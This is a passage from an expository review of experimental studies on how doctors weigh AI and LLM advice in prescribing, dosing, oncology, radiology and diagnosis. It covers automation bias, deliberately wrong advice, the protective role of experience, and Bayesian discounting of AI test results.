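By the panel's standard, that is a lot of under-reliance. But these clinicians, who had typically prescribed antidepressants for ten years, averaged only 0.357 unaided, less than they would have scored by making a "fair" choice every time. They may choose badly, or the panel's five academics from the north-eastern United States may have preferences that many competent colleagues don't share. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The harm from wrong advice is easier to believe, because published guidelines also rank a drug such as venlafaxine lower for the patient with heart disease.

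Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation shown with the advice across scenarios, and every clinician saw all four versions. One gave no explanation, and another gave only an uninformative statement that the recommendation was based on diagnosis codes. A third listed four features of the patient's history, and the fourth gave experts' prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone who can't sleep. None of the four significantly improved choices when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, clinicians scored 0.262 with the list of features, significantly below their unaided score. But they scored 0.298 after wrong advice with no explanation, and the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that the list itself caused the drop.

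Clinicians with no knowledge of machine learning chose the AI's recommendation 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the advice as more useful. As in the MedAssist experiment, clinicians' stated views of the AI poorly predicted how they used it.

### Fluid and drug doses in sepsis

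Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. The right doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to set both doses for the next hour, using records from 24 real patients.

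Each doctor saw different patients under each of four conditions. The screen showed the record alone, the record with the range of doses other doctors had given similar patients, the record with the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or the record with those doses and the five patient features that contributed most to them. The researchers compared the doses that different doctors gave the same patient.

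Doctors who saw the AI's doses chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the record. The difference was 85 ml an hour when the AI's doses came with an explanation and 70 ml an hour when doctors saw their peers' doses instead. Vasopressor doses followed the same pattern. The effect of seeing the AI's doses was statistically significant with or without an explanation, but the effect of seeing peers' doses was not. The explanation had no measurable additional effect, and doctors who called it useful followed the AI no more closely than the others.

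Nagendran and colleagues counted a difference in either direction as positive, so the 90 ml doesn't measure how far the AI pulled doctors towards its own dose. Even two groups of doctors looking at identical screens would have shown some difference. The effects of AI and peer advice are also hard to compare, because the AI gave one number while the peer display gave a range, and the doses differed. Peer behaviour can still matter, as in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), another sepsis study, where seeing what peers had done led many clinicians to second-guess their first choice.

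AI advice brought the doctors' doses closer together when the recommended dose was lower than they would have given unaided, but spread them out when it was higher, presumably because some doctors accepted the larger dose and others did not. Peers' doses had the same effect. A hospital that installs such a tool to standardize care could therefore make doses vary more for some patients. Because sepsis dosing has no agreed standard, the experiment cannot show whether any of the new doses were better.

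### Doses before and after the advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients, and the researchers recorded the doctor's chosen dose before and after the AI's advice. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations and made two of the six unsafe by setting extreme over- or underdoses. This approach only requires agreement that some doses are clearly bad, so it works without a single best dose.

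Doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 cases (46%). They shifted vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but shifted fluid doses less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour, compared with 80 after safe advice). These raw shifts are hard to interpret because the unsafe recommendations were much further from the doses the doctors had planned. The weight of advice, which adjusts for that gap, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

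That result seems to conflict with the study's main finding that doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine had been about to carry them out. But a doctor can reject an extreme dose and still move their own dose towards it. The 76 unsafe cases are also too few to rule out a real difference in weight.

### When the best plan is next to the AI's

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* examined how physicians respond to flawed AI advice, using a panel and a measure of partial shifts in their decisions. In late 2025, 228 US critical care physicians made decisions about complex cases drawn from a set of six. The AI's treatment policy had looked better than the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but not in several kinds of complex case.

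Five experienced intensive care physicians, who did not see the AI's output, rated 14 to 16 possible plans for each patient case on a scale from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The top-rated plans counted as optimal, and a case could have up to four. Physicians working without AI chose an optimal plan in 47.1% of decisions. They disagreed widely, choosing an average of 7.7 different plans per case.

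Physicians who saw one recommended treatment chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Their improvement over unaided physicians may be due to chance (p = 0.077), but they clearly did better than physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid (42.9%). Physicians who saw a list of two or three options to consider chose an optimal plan 47.9% of the time, about the same as those without AI.

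The treatment grid suggests why physicians could make decent decisions after poor advice. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians chose a plan next to it on the grid, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians (p = 0.09). These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Many of the poor recommendations were apparently close to a good plan, such as a sensible amount of fluid with the wrong vasopressor plan, so a physician who accepted half the advice could end up with a good treatment. Doctors would not have the same opportunity if the AI's recommendations were further from a good plan.

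Counting only top-rated plans is a harsh test because it gives a physician who chose a helpful second-best plan no more credit than one who chose a harmful plan. The panel thought at least three plans per case were somewhat likely to help. The researchers repeated the analysis with the full seven-point ratings and reached the same conclusions about the differences between groups.

### Changing a radiation dose partway through treatment

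Cancer doctors usually divide radiotherapy into sessions and measure each session's dose in grays (Gy). In Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues' *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), the standard was 30 sessions of 2 Gy for lung cancer and five of 10 Gy for liver cancer. Doctors reviewed past patients' cases as they stood partway through treatment and set the dose for the remaining sessions. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system called ARCliDS, with its estimates of tumour control and complications at each dose, and set the dose again.

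Nine doctors assessed eight lung patients and changed 41 of 72 decisions (57%). Eight doctors assessed nine liver patients and changed 34 of 72 (47%). Doctors tended to change their dose more when the AI's dose was further from their own, and they usually moved toward the AI's dose. About three quarters of the lung changes raised the dose, and about three quarters of the liver changes lowered it.

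On lung cancer, some doctors changed every decision after seeing the AI's advice, and two changed none. One of those two wrote that several high-quality trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose. The same doctor was open to advice about liver cancer, and in one case cut the dose from 7 Gy to 4 Gy after the AI recommended 4.2 Gy. The weight of advice in that case is (4 − 7) / (4.2 − 7), or 1.07, which means the doctor cut the dose slightly more than the AI recommended.

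Niraula and colleagues had no correct doses to compare these with. They found that doctors agreed more after the advice, though agreement started very low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. Doctors who have all seen the same number will tend to agree more whether or not the number is right.

The researchers also scored each dose by multiplying the estimated chance of controlling the tumour by the estimated chance of avoiding complications. A dose with an 80% chance of control and a 20% chance of complications would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The median change was −0.0011 for lung cancer and +0.0034 for liver cancer. Niraula and colleagues call this an overall improvement, which seems generous because the changes are tiny and the estimates come from ARCliDS itself. A better score means only that the doctors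 moved towards doses the software predicted would work. No group of doctors reconsidered their doses without the AI, so some changes may have been unrelated to its advice.

### Watson for Oncology

Hospitals often take difficult cancer cases to a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, radiologists, cancer physicians and other specialists agree on a plan. In the 2010s IBM sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, an AI system for these decisions. It had learned from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and it sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

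The largest test of Watson's influence took place at a cancer centre in Bangalore, India. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, followed a tumour board that decided on a plan, then reviewed it after seeing Watson's recommendation and the supporting evidence. According to OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology*, the patients had breast, lung or colorectal cancer, and the board changed its decision in 13.6% of cases between 2016 and 2018. That share includes cases where Watson already agreed with the board, so the board must have changed its decision in a larger share of the cases where they disagreed.

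Most of the board's changes came after Watson suggested newer or more personalized treatments, according to *IBM Watson Health's clinical support in cancer care proven by multiple studies* in Becker's Hospital Review. Newer treatments are not necessarily better for the patient. The board itself gave the reasons for its changes, and one of the researchers had retired from IBM.

Watson had less effect on three US breast cancer specialists. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, the specialists, without seeing Watson's advice, chose a treatment it rated acceptable 87.9% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from a small group of cases, and seeing Watson's output for those cases did not change the specialists' choices.

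Many Watson studies measured only how often it agreed with doctors, and the rate varied widely. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, includes a stomach cancer study in which Watson agreed with doctors in 77% of stage I cases but only 48% of stage IV cases. Low agreement might mean that Watson was wrong, that the doctors were wrong, or that Watson's advice reflected a different medical culture from theirs. In the US study, the specialist who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed with Watson more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

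News reports had already described shortcomings in IBM's health AI when *As IBM Moves Forward, Study Finds Promise in Watson Health Decision-Making* (Spike, 2019) covered the Bangalore result in June 2019. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

### LLM advice to a tumour board

Newer studies have tested LLMs instead of Watson, and several also measure only agreement. In *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* (2025), ChatGPT-4o agreed with a head and neck tumour board on 21 of 25 simulated cases, and Llama 3 on 23.

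In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM advice affected real cancer plans. At a university hospital in Mainz, Germany, the board discussed 17 patients as usual and reached a decision, then saw recommendations from two small LLMs, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b. The models ran on an ordinary laptop so that patient data stayed inside the hospital.

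The board changed one of 17 plans (6%, plausible range 0% to 29%). One model's output included an unrelated CT finding that nobody had followed up, so the board added an examination. This looks like a real improvement, and it didn't require deciding which cancer treatment was best.

The low rate is weak evidence of how persuasive LLMs are. The ethics committee allowed the board to change a plan only if an LLM raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged, so doctors could not change a plan just because they came to prefer the LLM's treatment. The models were also much weaker than the leading LLMs of 2026. Each matched the board's first-line treatment in fewer than half the cases, and they sometimes overlooked previous radiotherapy or mistook a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour. Board members marked gemma-3-12b's advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings and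 gpt-oss-20b's in 17%.

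## What happens when the AI's advice is wrong?

The tumour board in Mainz had already decided on each patient's plan when its members read the LLMs' recommendations and marked some as hazardous. Doctors who read wrong advice while they are still deciding are more easily misled, and in experiments many follow it. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily.

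Researchers first described this tendency in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Autopilots did not end crashes, and *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, attributes this partly to human complacency and imperfect automated guidance. The article cites Skitka and colleagues, who argued that people given automated cues are less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they already have.

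A pilot who relies on an automated warning system can act on a false warning, which researchers call an error of commission, or miss a real problem because no warning sounded, which they call an error of omission.

Doctors make errors of both omission and commission. *Black Box Warning* cites a study that found errors of commission: clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

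The clearest evidence on errors of omission comes from an experiment, also reviewed by Sánchez, with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Each reader examined 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening service would meet. But because it compared readers with and without AI, it shows that the AI made them worse at finding the cancers it failed to mark.

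### A trial of wrong advice from ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians make errors of commission when using an LLM in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial was first released as a preprint and later published in full in a journal. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

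Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's unmodified recommendations, and half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

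Under the plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored these answers without knowing which group they came from.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The score for the most likely diagnosis was also lower with flawed advice, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

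These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the entire unadjusted gap of 11.6 points must come from the other three, where it would be about 23 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

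Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT's recommendations, so the 14-point gap is the difference between physicians given good advice and those given partly bad advice. It does not show whether these physicians would have done better without AI. If they would have scored 65% on these cases working alone, even the flawed advice helped on balance, because the three sound recommendations raised scores more than the three bad ones lowered them. If they would have scored 80% alone, the flawed advice did harm.

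The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained comparison group. The trial does show that the course was not enough to prevent the errors. A later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

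Qazi and colleagues concluded that wrong LLM recommendations harm diagnosis by inducing automation bias, and that hospitals need robust safeguards before they use LLMs widely. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that bad information from a colleague would mislead a doctor too. They argued that doctors should defer to the AI, scrutinize it or collaborate with it depending on how well the doctor and the AI each perform.

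Sánchez describes a study in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. So at least some of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice when the answer is uncertain.

A doctor who has found ChatGPT right nearly every time has some reason to trust its next answer. She will score lower if an experimenter secretly makes half of its answers wrong, but that alone doesn't make her trust unreasonable. To show a bias towards machines, Qazi and colleagues would have needed a group that read the same wrong text attributed to a human colleague.

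But the physicians could consult reference works, and the researchers intended the errors to be ones a trained doctor could spot. Many physicians evidently missed them, which would be just as bad for a patient even if a colleague could have misled the doctor as easily. A colleague's mistake also tends to affect only the few patients he is asked about, whereas a fault in a widely used AI system can reach every doctor who consults it about the same problem. Safeguards are therefore still justified, even if the term "automation bias" is a little too strong.

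### When to defer and when to check

The second part of the reply is a rule for using AI, and a hypothetical example shows why relative performance matters so much. Suppose an AI system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor who reviews every answer corrects 25 of the 50 mistakes. If she also overrules more than 25 of the 950 correct answers (2.6%), the final decisions are worse than the AI's own, and few people review accurately enough to avoid that.

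Now suppose the AI is right in only 700 cases. If the doctor corrects half of its 300 mistakes, she gains 150 right answers. Her review would then lower accuracy only if she wrongly overruled more than 150 of the 700 correct answers (21%). The same habit of checking can therefore lower accuracy with an excellent system and raise it with a mediocre one.

An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 takes this reasoning further. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, and that human attempts to correct its errors are likely to make the results worse. The experiments with deliberate errors can't refute this, because they make the AI wrong far more often than such a system would be. They do show that when doctors defer to the AI, its remaining mistakes reach the patient. Counting right answers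 also treats all mistakes as equal, but a doctor who overrules ten harmless recommendations to stop one fatal dose has probably made the right choice, even though she has lowered her accuracy.

The rule's main weakness is that a doctor has to know how the AI performs on cases like the one in front of her. An overall average may not help, because an AI system that is right 95% of the time could be right in 99% of common cases and 60% of unusual ones, and she may not know which kind she has. Performance can also change without notice, as ChatGPT's advice on Goh and colleagues' chest-pain case did between 2023 and 2024.

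Sánchez gives an example of how long poor performance can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that warns staff about possible sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of noticing the overall pattern.

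Qazi's physicians could only learn that half of the AI's recommendations were unreliable by catching the errors. A doctor who uses the same tool for months can also see how her patients do, but adjusting her trust accordingly doesn't seem to work well, even though it would be the natural way to put the rule into practice.

### How a wrong label can hide its own error

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians repeated evidence that an AI system was wrong and measured whether they noticed. They recruited people who said they were doctors through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. The first experiment had 105 participants, who had worked for an average of 13 years, and the second had 118, who had worked for an average of 11.

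Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug that was still in development. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor saw each patient's label before deciding, and learned immediately afterward whether the patient had recovered.

The labels made no difference to whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). Vinas and colleagues took the true value to be the difference between the two recovery rates, so it was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

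The doctors followed the labels. In the first experiment they treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones, and in the second they treated 78% and 37%. They also rated the drug as more effective for the "high" patients in both experiments. Multiplying the treatment rates by the programmed recovery rates gives a picture of what the average doctor saw, rounded here to whole patients:

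| Experiment | AI label | Treated (recovered) | Untreated (recovered) | Judged effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 27 (19) | 3 (1) | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low | 17 (12) | 13 (3) | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | High | 23 (16) | 7 (5) | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low | 11 (8) | 19 (13) | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctor starts with only the label to guide her, so she gives the drug to nearly all the "high" patients and to about half of the others. The drug works, so by the end she has seen about five more recoveries among the "high" patients. She expected this difference because of the label, but it came from her own prescribing.

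She could have discovered the error by comparing only the patients she treated. Of these, 19 of 27 "high" patients and 12 of 17 "low" patients recovered, or about 70% in each group. She has much less evidence about how much the drug helps "high" patients, because she left only three of them untreated.

In the second experiment, 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered, so a doctor who simply counted recoveries would have found no support for the AI's label. However, she saw 16 "high" patients take the drug and get better, compared with only eight "low" patients. If she mainly remembers those successes, the drug seems to work, and to work best where the AI predicted it would. She would see that untreated patients recovered just as often only if she gave them equal attention. Psychologists call the mistaken belief that the drug works an illusion of causality, and it is most common when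 people use a treatment often and most patients recover anyway.

The doctors' ratings are consistent with this account. Those who gave the drug to more of the "low" patients also rated it more effective for those patients, with a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second (where 1 is a perfect match). Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations can't prove what caused what. A doctor who had come to believe the drug worked would also prescribe it more.

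The two mistakes would hurt patients in different ways. When the drug worked, the average doctor withheld it from 13 of the 30 "low" patients, which lowered each one's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. When the drug was useless, the "high" patients mostly received it, and in a real clinic it might have replaced a treatment that worked.

### What the doctors could have learned

Some of this behaviour can be defended. Sixty patients is a small sample, and with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 14 percentage points between their recovery rates about a third of the time. A doctor who initially trusted the label could reasonably keep some of that trust after seeing such a gap. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and probably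 assumed that someone had validated the AI.

The question about effectiveness may also have caused confusion. The doctors' ratings for the "high" patients were 69.5 and 67.6, close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported how often recovery followed the drug, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That is a poor way to judge a drug, but it is a different mistake from failing to notice the evidence. However, this mistake can't explain why the doctors rated the drug about 20 points lower for the "low" patients, who recovered at the same rate when treated.

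The experiments do not show how much of the effect was specific to AI, because no group saw the same labels from a non-AI source, such as a consultant or a laboratory test. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in two experiments with members of the public, using labels that they did not explicitly attribute to AI. In the first experiment with doctors, those who rated the system as more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more closely. These results suggest that a wrong label from any trusted source would have had much the same effect, as one would expect from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument about colleagues.

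The second experiment also had no group without labels, so it can't show that AI made the doctors believe in a useless drug. They might have believed in it anyway. The random labels do establish the difference between the two groups of patients.

The results are discouraging for the rule about relative performance. These doctors got immediate, truthful feedback on every decision, which is rare in ordinary practice, and on average they still did not work out that the AI's labels were worthless. In ordinary practice, a doctor would also have good reason not to withhold a promising drug just to test a label. Someone other than the individual doctor probably has to measure how well the AI performs, using records from many patients.

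### Does experience protect doctors?

Doctors who can't rely on feedback may still recognize wrong advice using what they already know. Researchers have tested this mainly in radiology, where they can show the same images to readers with different amounts of experience.

The best-known experiment is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

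In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine readers to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Each reader assessed the scans with and without AI, and in some cases the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

In the most recent of these studies, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote and two radiologists checked. Each report came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk", and about half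 of these estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

| Study | What counts as right | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | BI-RADS category | Right advice, then wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim, Schramm and colleagues | Healthy scan rated as unremarkable | No AI, then false AI mark | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
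| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Next step for the patient | Right advice, then wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

In all three studies, wrong advice harmed the least experienced readers most. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still lost 37 percentage points of accuracy, but the most experienced group in the other two studies barely changed.

Dratsch and colleagues did not compare their radiologists with radiologists reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore reflects the loss of any benefit from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. The study by Kim, Schramm and colleagues included readings without AI, so it gives better evidence that a false mark makes inexperienced readers perform worse than they would alone. But its percentages come from only 30 readings per group.

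Dratsch's results also show that correct advice can hide inexperience. When the suggestions were right, the least and most experienced radiologists scored within three points of each other. A hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that its juniors were nearly as good as its seniors.

The residents' study is the most relevant of the three to treatment because it scored the choice of next step as well as the reading. When the estimate wrongly suggested a low risk of cancer, early-stage residents chose the right next step for malignant cases in 12 of 25 decisions (48%), compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when the estimate was correct. Advanced residents chose the right step 24 times when the estimate was wrong and 22 times when it was correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

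The advanced residents also recognized the bad estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The early-stage residents' median fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have had some doubts, but not enough to overrule the AI.

These residents had an easier task in one respect than Dratsch's radiologists, who had to interpret the images themselves. The residents read reports that already described the findings, so anyone who knew what the descriptions implied could check the estimate against them. This may be why experience protected the residents almost completely and the radiologists only in part, though the studies also differed in many other ways. The advanced residents had both more years of training and the breast-imaging rotation, so the study can't show how much each protected them.

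Not every study finds that experience helps. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found that radiologists' average number of errors did not differ significantly with their experience of reading mammograms or using AI. A pilot study can easily miss a real difference, but this result is a reason not to assume that experience alone protects against errors.

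A more likely explanation is that experience helps when it gives the doctor something to check the advice against. Festor and colleagues' intensive care doctors would have stopped most of the extreme doses in the simulated ward because they knew what a normal dose looked like. Vinas's doctors had more than a decade of experience on average, but the disease was invented, so they had no experience of it. Many real queries fall between these two cases. For example, surgeons ask OpenEvidence about other fields, where seniority in surgery may offer little protection against wrong advice.

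## When and why do doctors discount AI advice?

The senior radiology residents who distrusted the bad risk estimates were right, but the same caution can lead a doctor to reject good advice. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians turned down the top recommendation in most of the scenarios where it was the antidepressant an expert panel preferred. Whether that recommendation was good advice depends on whether the panel's preference was right. To show that doctors give AI advice too little weight, researchers need a standard for how much weight it deserves.

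### How far a result should move a doctor

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides that standard. It works with odds. A doctor who sees a 40% chance of infection puts the odds at 40 to 60, or 0.67. When a test result arrives, she multiplies these prior odds by the result's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the result is in patients with the infection than in patients without it:

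posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the likelihood ratio is 4, the posterior odds are 0.67 × 4 = 2.67. Converting back to a probability gives 2.67 / (1 + 2.67), or about 73%. A ratio of 1 would leave her estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower it.

The same likelihood ratio changes doctors' estimates by different amounts, depending on where they start. A result that takes one doctor from 40% to 73% takes another from 90% to only 97%, so a small change doesn't necessarily mean the doctor is stubborn. The rule also assumes that the doctor knows the likelihood ratio and that the result adds information she hasn't already taken into account, and either assumption can fail with AI advice.

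### The same result under two labels

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, compared an AI prediction with a test that every family doctor knows. In late 2025 they surveyed primary care physicians in Denmark and analysed answers from 372 physicians at 346 clinics. Each physician read six fictional cases of women aged 22 to 35 with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics cure bacterial infections but not the other conditions that cause similar symptoms. A laboratory culture takes two to four days, so the physician usually has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before the result arrives.

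The physicians estimated each woman's probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe, then did both again after seeing a positive or negative result. For 193 physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test for signs of white blood cells. For the other 179, it came from an imaginary AI tool that predicted the culture result from the patient's records and dipstick. The researchers asked this second group to assume the tool was clinically approved.

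The survey described both the dipstick and the AI tool as having a sensitivity of 80% (positive in 80% of infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (negative in 60% of uninfected patients). Both tests therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one.

Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points less after an AI result, which is the 41% reduction in the paper's abstract. The 41% is a share of the movement in percentage points, so it can't be used in the odds formula.

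Huang and colleagues also fitted a model to the logarithm of the odds, in which a coefficient of 1 means that physicians moved exactly as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. The coefficients for the dipstick were 1.07 after a positive result and 1.12 after a negative one. For the AI tool they were 0.87 and 0.55. The table shows what the fitted model implies for a physician who starts at 40%:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
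|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 57% | 18% |
| Dipstick, all physicians | 60% | 17% |
| AI tool, all physicians | 56% | 28% |
| AI tool, only physicians who used it | 63% | 24% |

The AI group clearly discounted negative results. After a positive result, it ended up almost where it should have. Huang and colleagues write that both AI coefficients are significantly below 1, but they report p = 0.127 for the positive one, so that shortfall could be due to chance.

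The averages also hide a split among physicians. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The rest of the AI group responded to a positive AI result about as strongly as the dipstick group responded to a positive dipstick. This comparison slightly favors the AI, because it excludes the third of the AI group who responded least but very few of the dipstick group.

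### Why a third of the physicians ignored the tool

The researchers asked physicians to describe in their own words what they considered when deciding whether to use the AI's result. Those who used it tended to mention its accuracy, or that it had more data than they did. Those who ignored it were more likely to express general distrust, as one did by writing "I don't trust AI yet", or to object that they couldn't see how it worked.

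Nobody mentioned liability, which Ryan and colleagues had suggested as an influence on American doctors. Huang and colleagues point out that Danish patients rarely sue and that the country's compensation scheme doesn't assign blame to individual doctors.

The researchers used Danish registers to check whether the physicians who ignored the tool practised differently. Of 25 characteristics, only two had a clear link with using it. Users were less likely to work in clinics that relied heavily on phone consultations, and more likely to work in clinics that often used microscopes. With 25 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance, so these links are only suggestive. Age, sex, experience with generative AI and several measures of prescribing quality had no clear link with use, so the results don't suggest that the physicians who ignored the tool were older or worse doctors.

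Some scepticism may have been reasonable. A physician might suspect that the AI would do worse in her clinic than the survey claimed, as the Epic Sepsis Model did in hospitals. If she put its sensitivity at 70% and its specificity at 50%, her estimate should fall from 40% to 29% after a negative result, which is close to the AI group's estimate. But it should rise to only 48% after a positive result, and the group's rose to 56%. Distrust of the tool's accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation.

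The physician might also have reasoned that the AI's prediction partly repeated what she already knew. It drew on the patient's records, and she had already considered the patient's age and whether the patient had diabetes, whereas a dipstick measures something new. The overlap was probably small in these cases, because the list of data the tool used did not include the patient's current symptoms. This reasoning also would not explain why physicians discounted negative results so much more than positive ones.

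### Why negative results counted for too little

A negative result from either the dipstick or the AI tool was stronger evidence than a positive one, because it divided the odds by three while a positive result doubled them. Physicians accounted for this with the dipstick, changing their estimates more after a negative result. With the AI tool, they changed their estimates by about the same amount in log odds after either result, as did the subgroup who used the tool.

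Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Medical students learn that a negative result on a highly sensitive test helps rule out a disease, and Danish doctors learn this specifically about the dipstick. They had no such rule for the AI, and reading its sensitivity and specificity did not give them one. If this is right, doctors who used the dipstick result correctly were probably applying a rule of thumb rather than calculating, and they would need a similar rule for each new AI tool.

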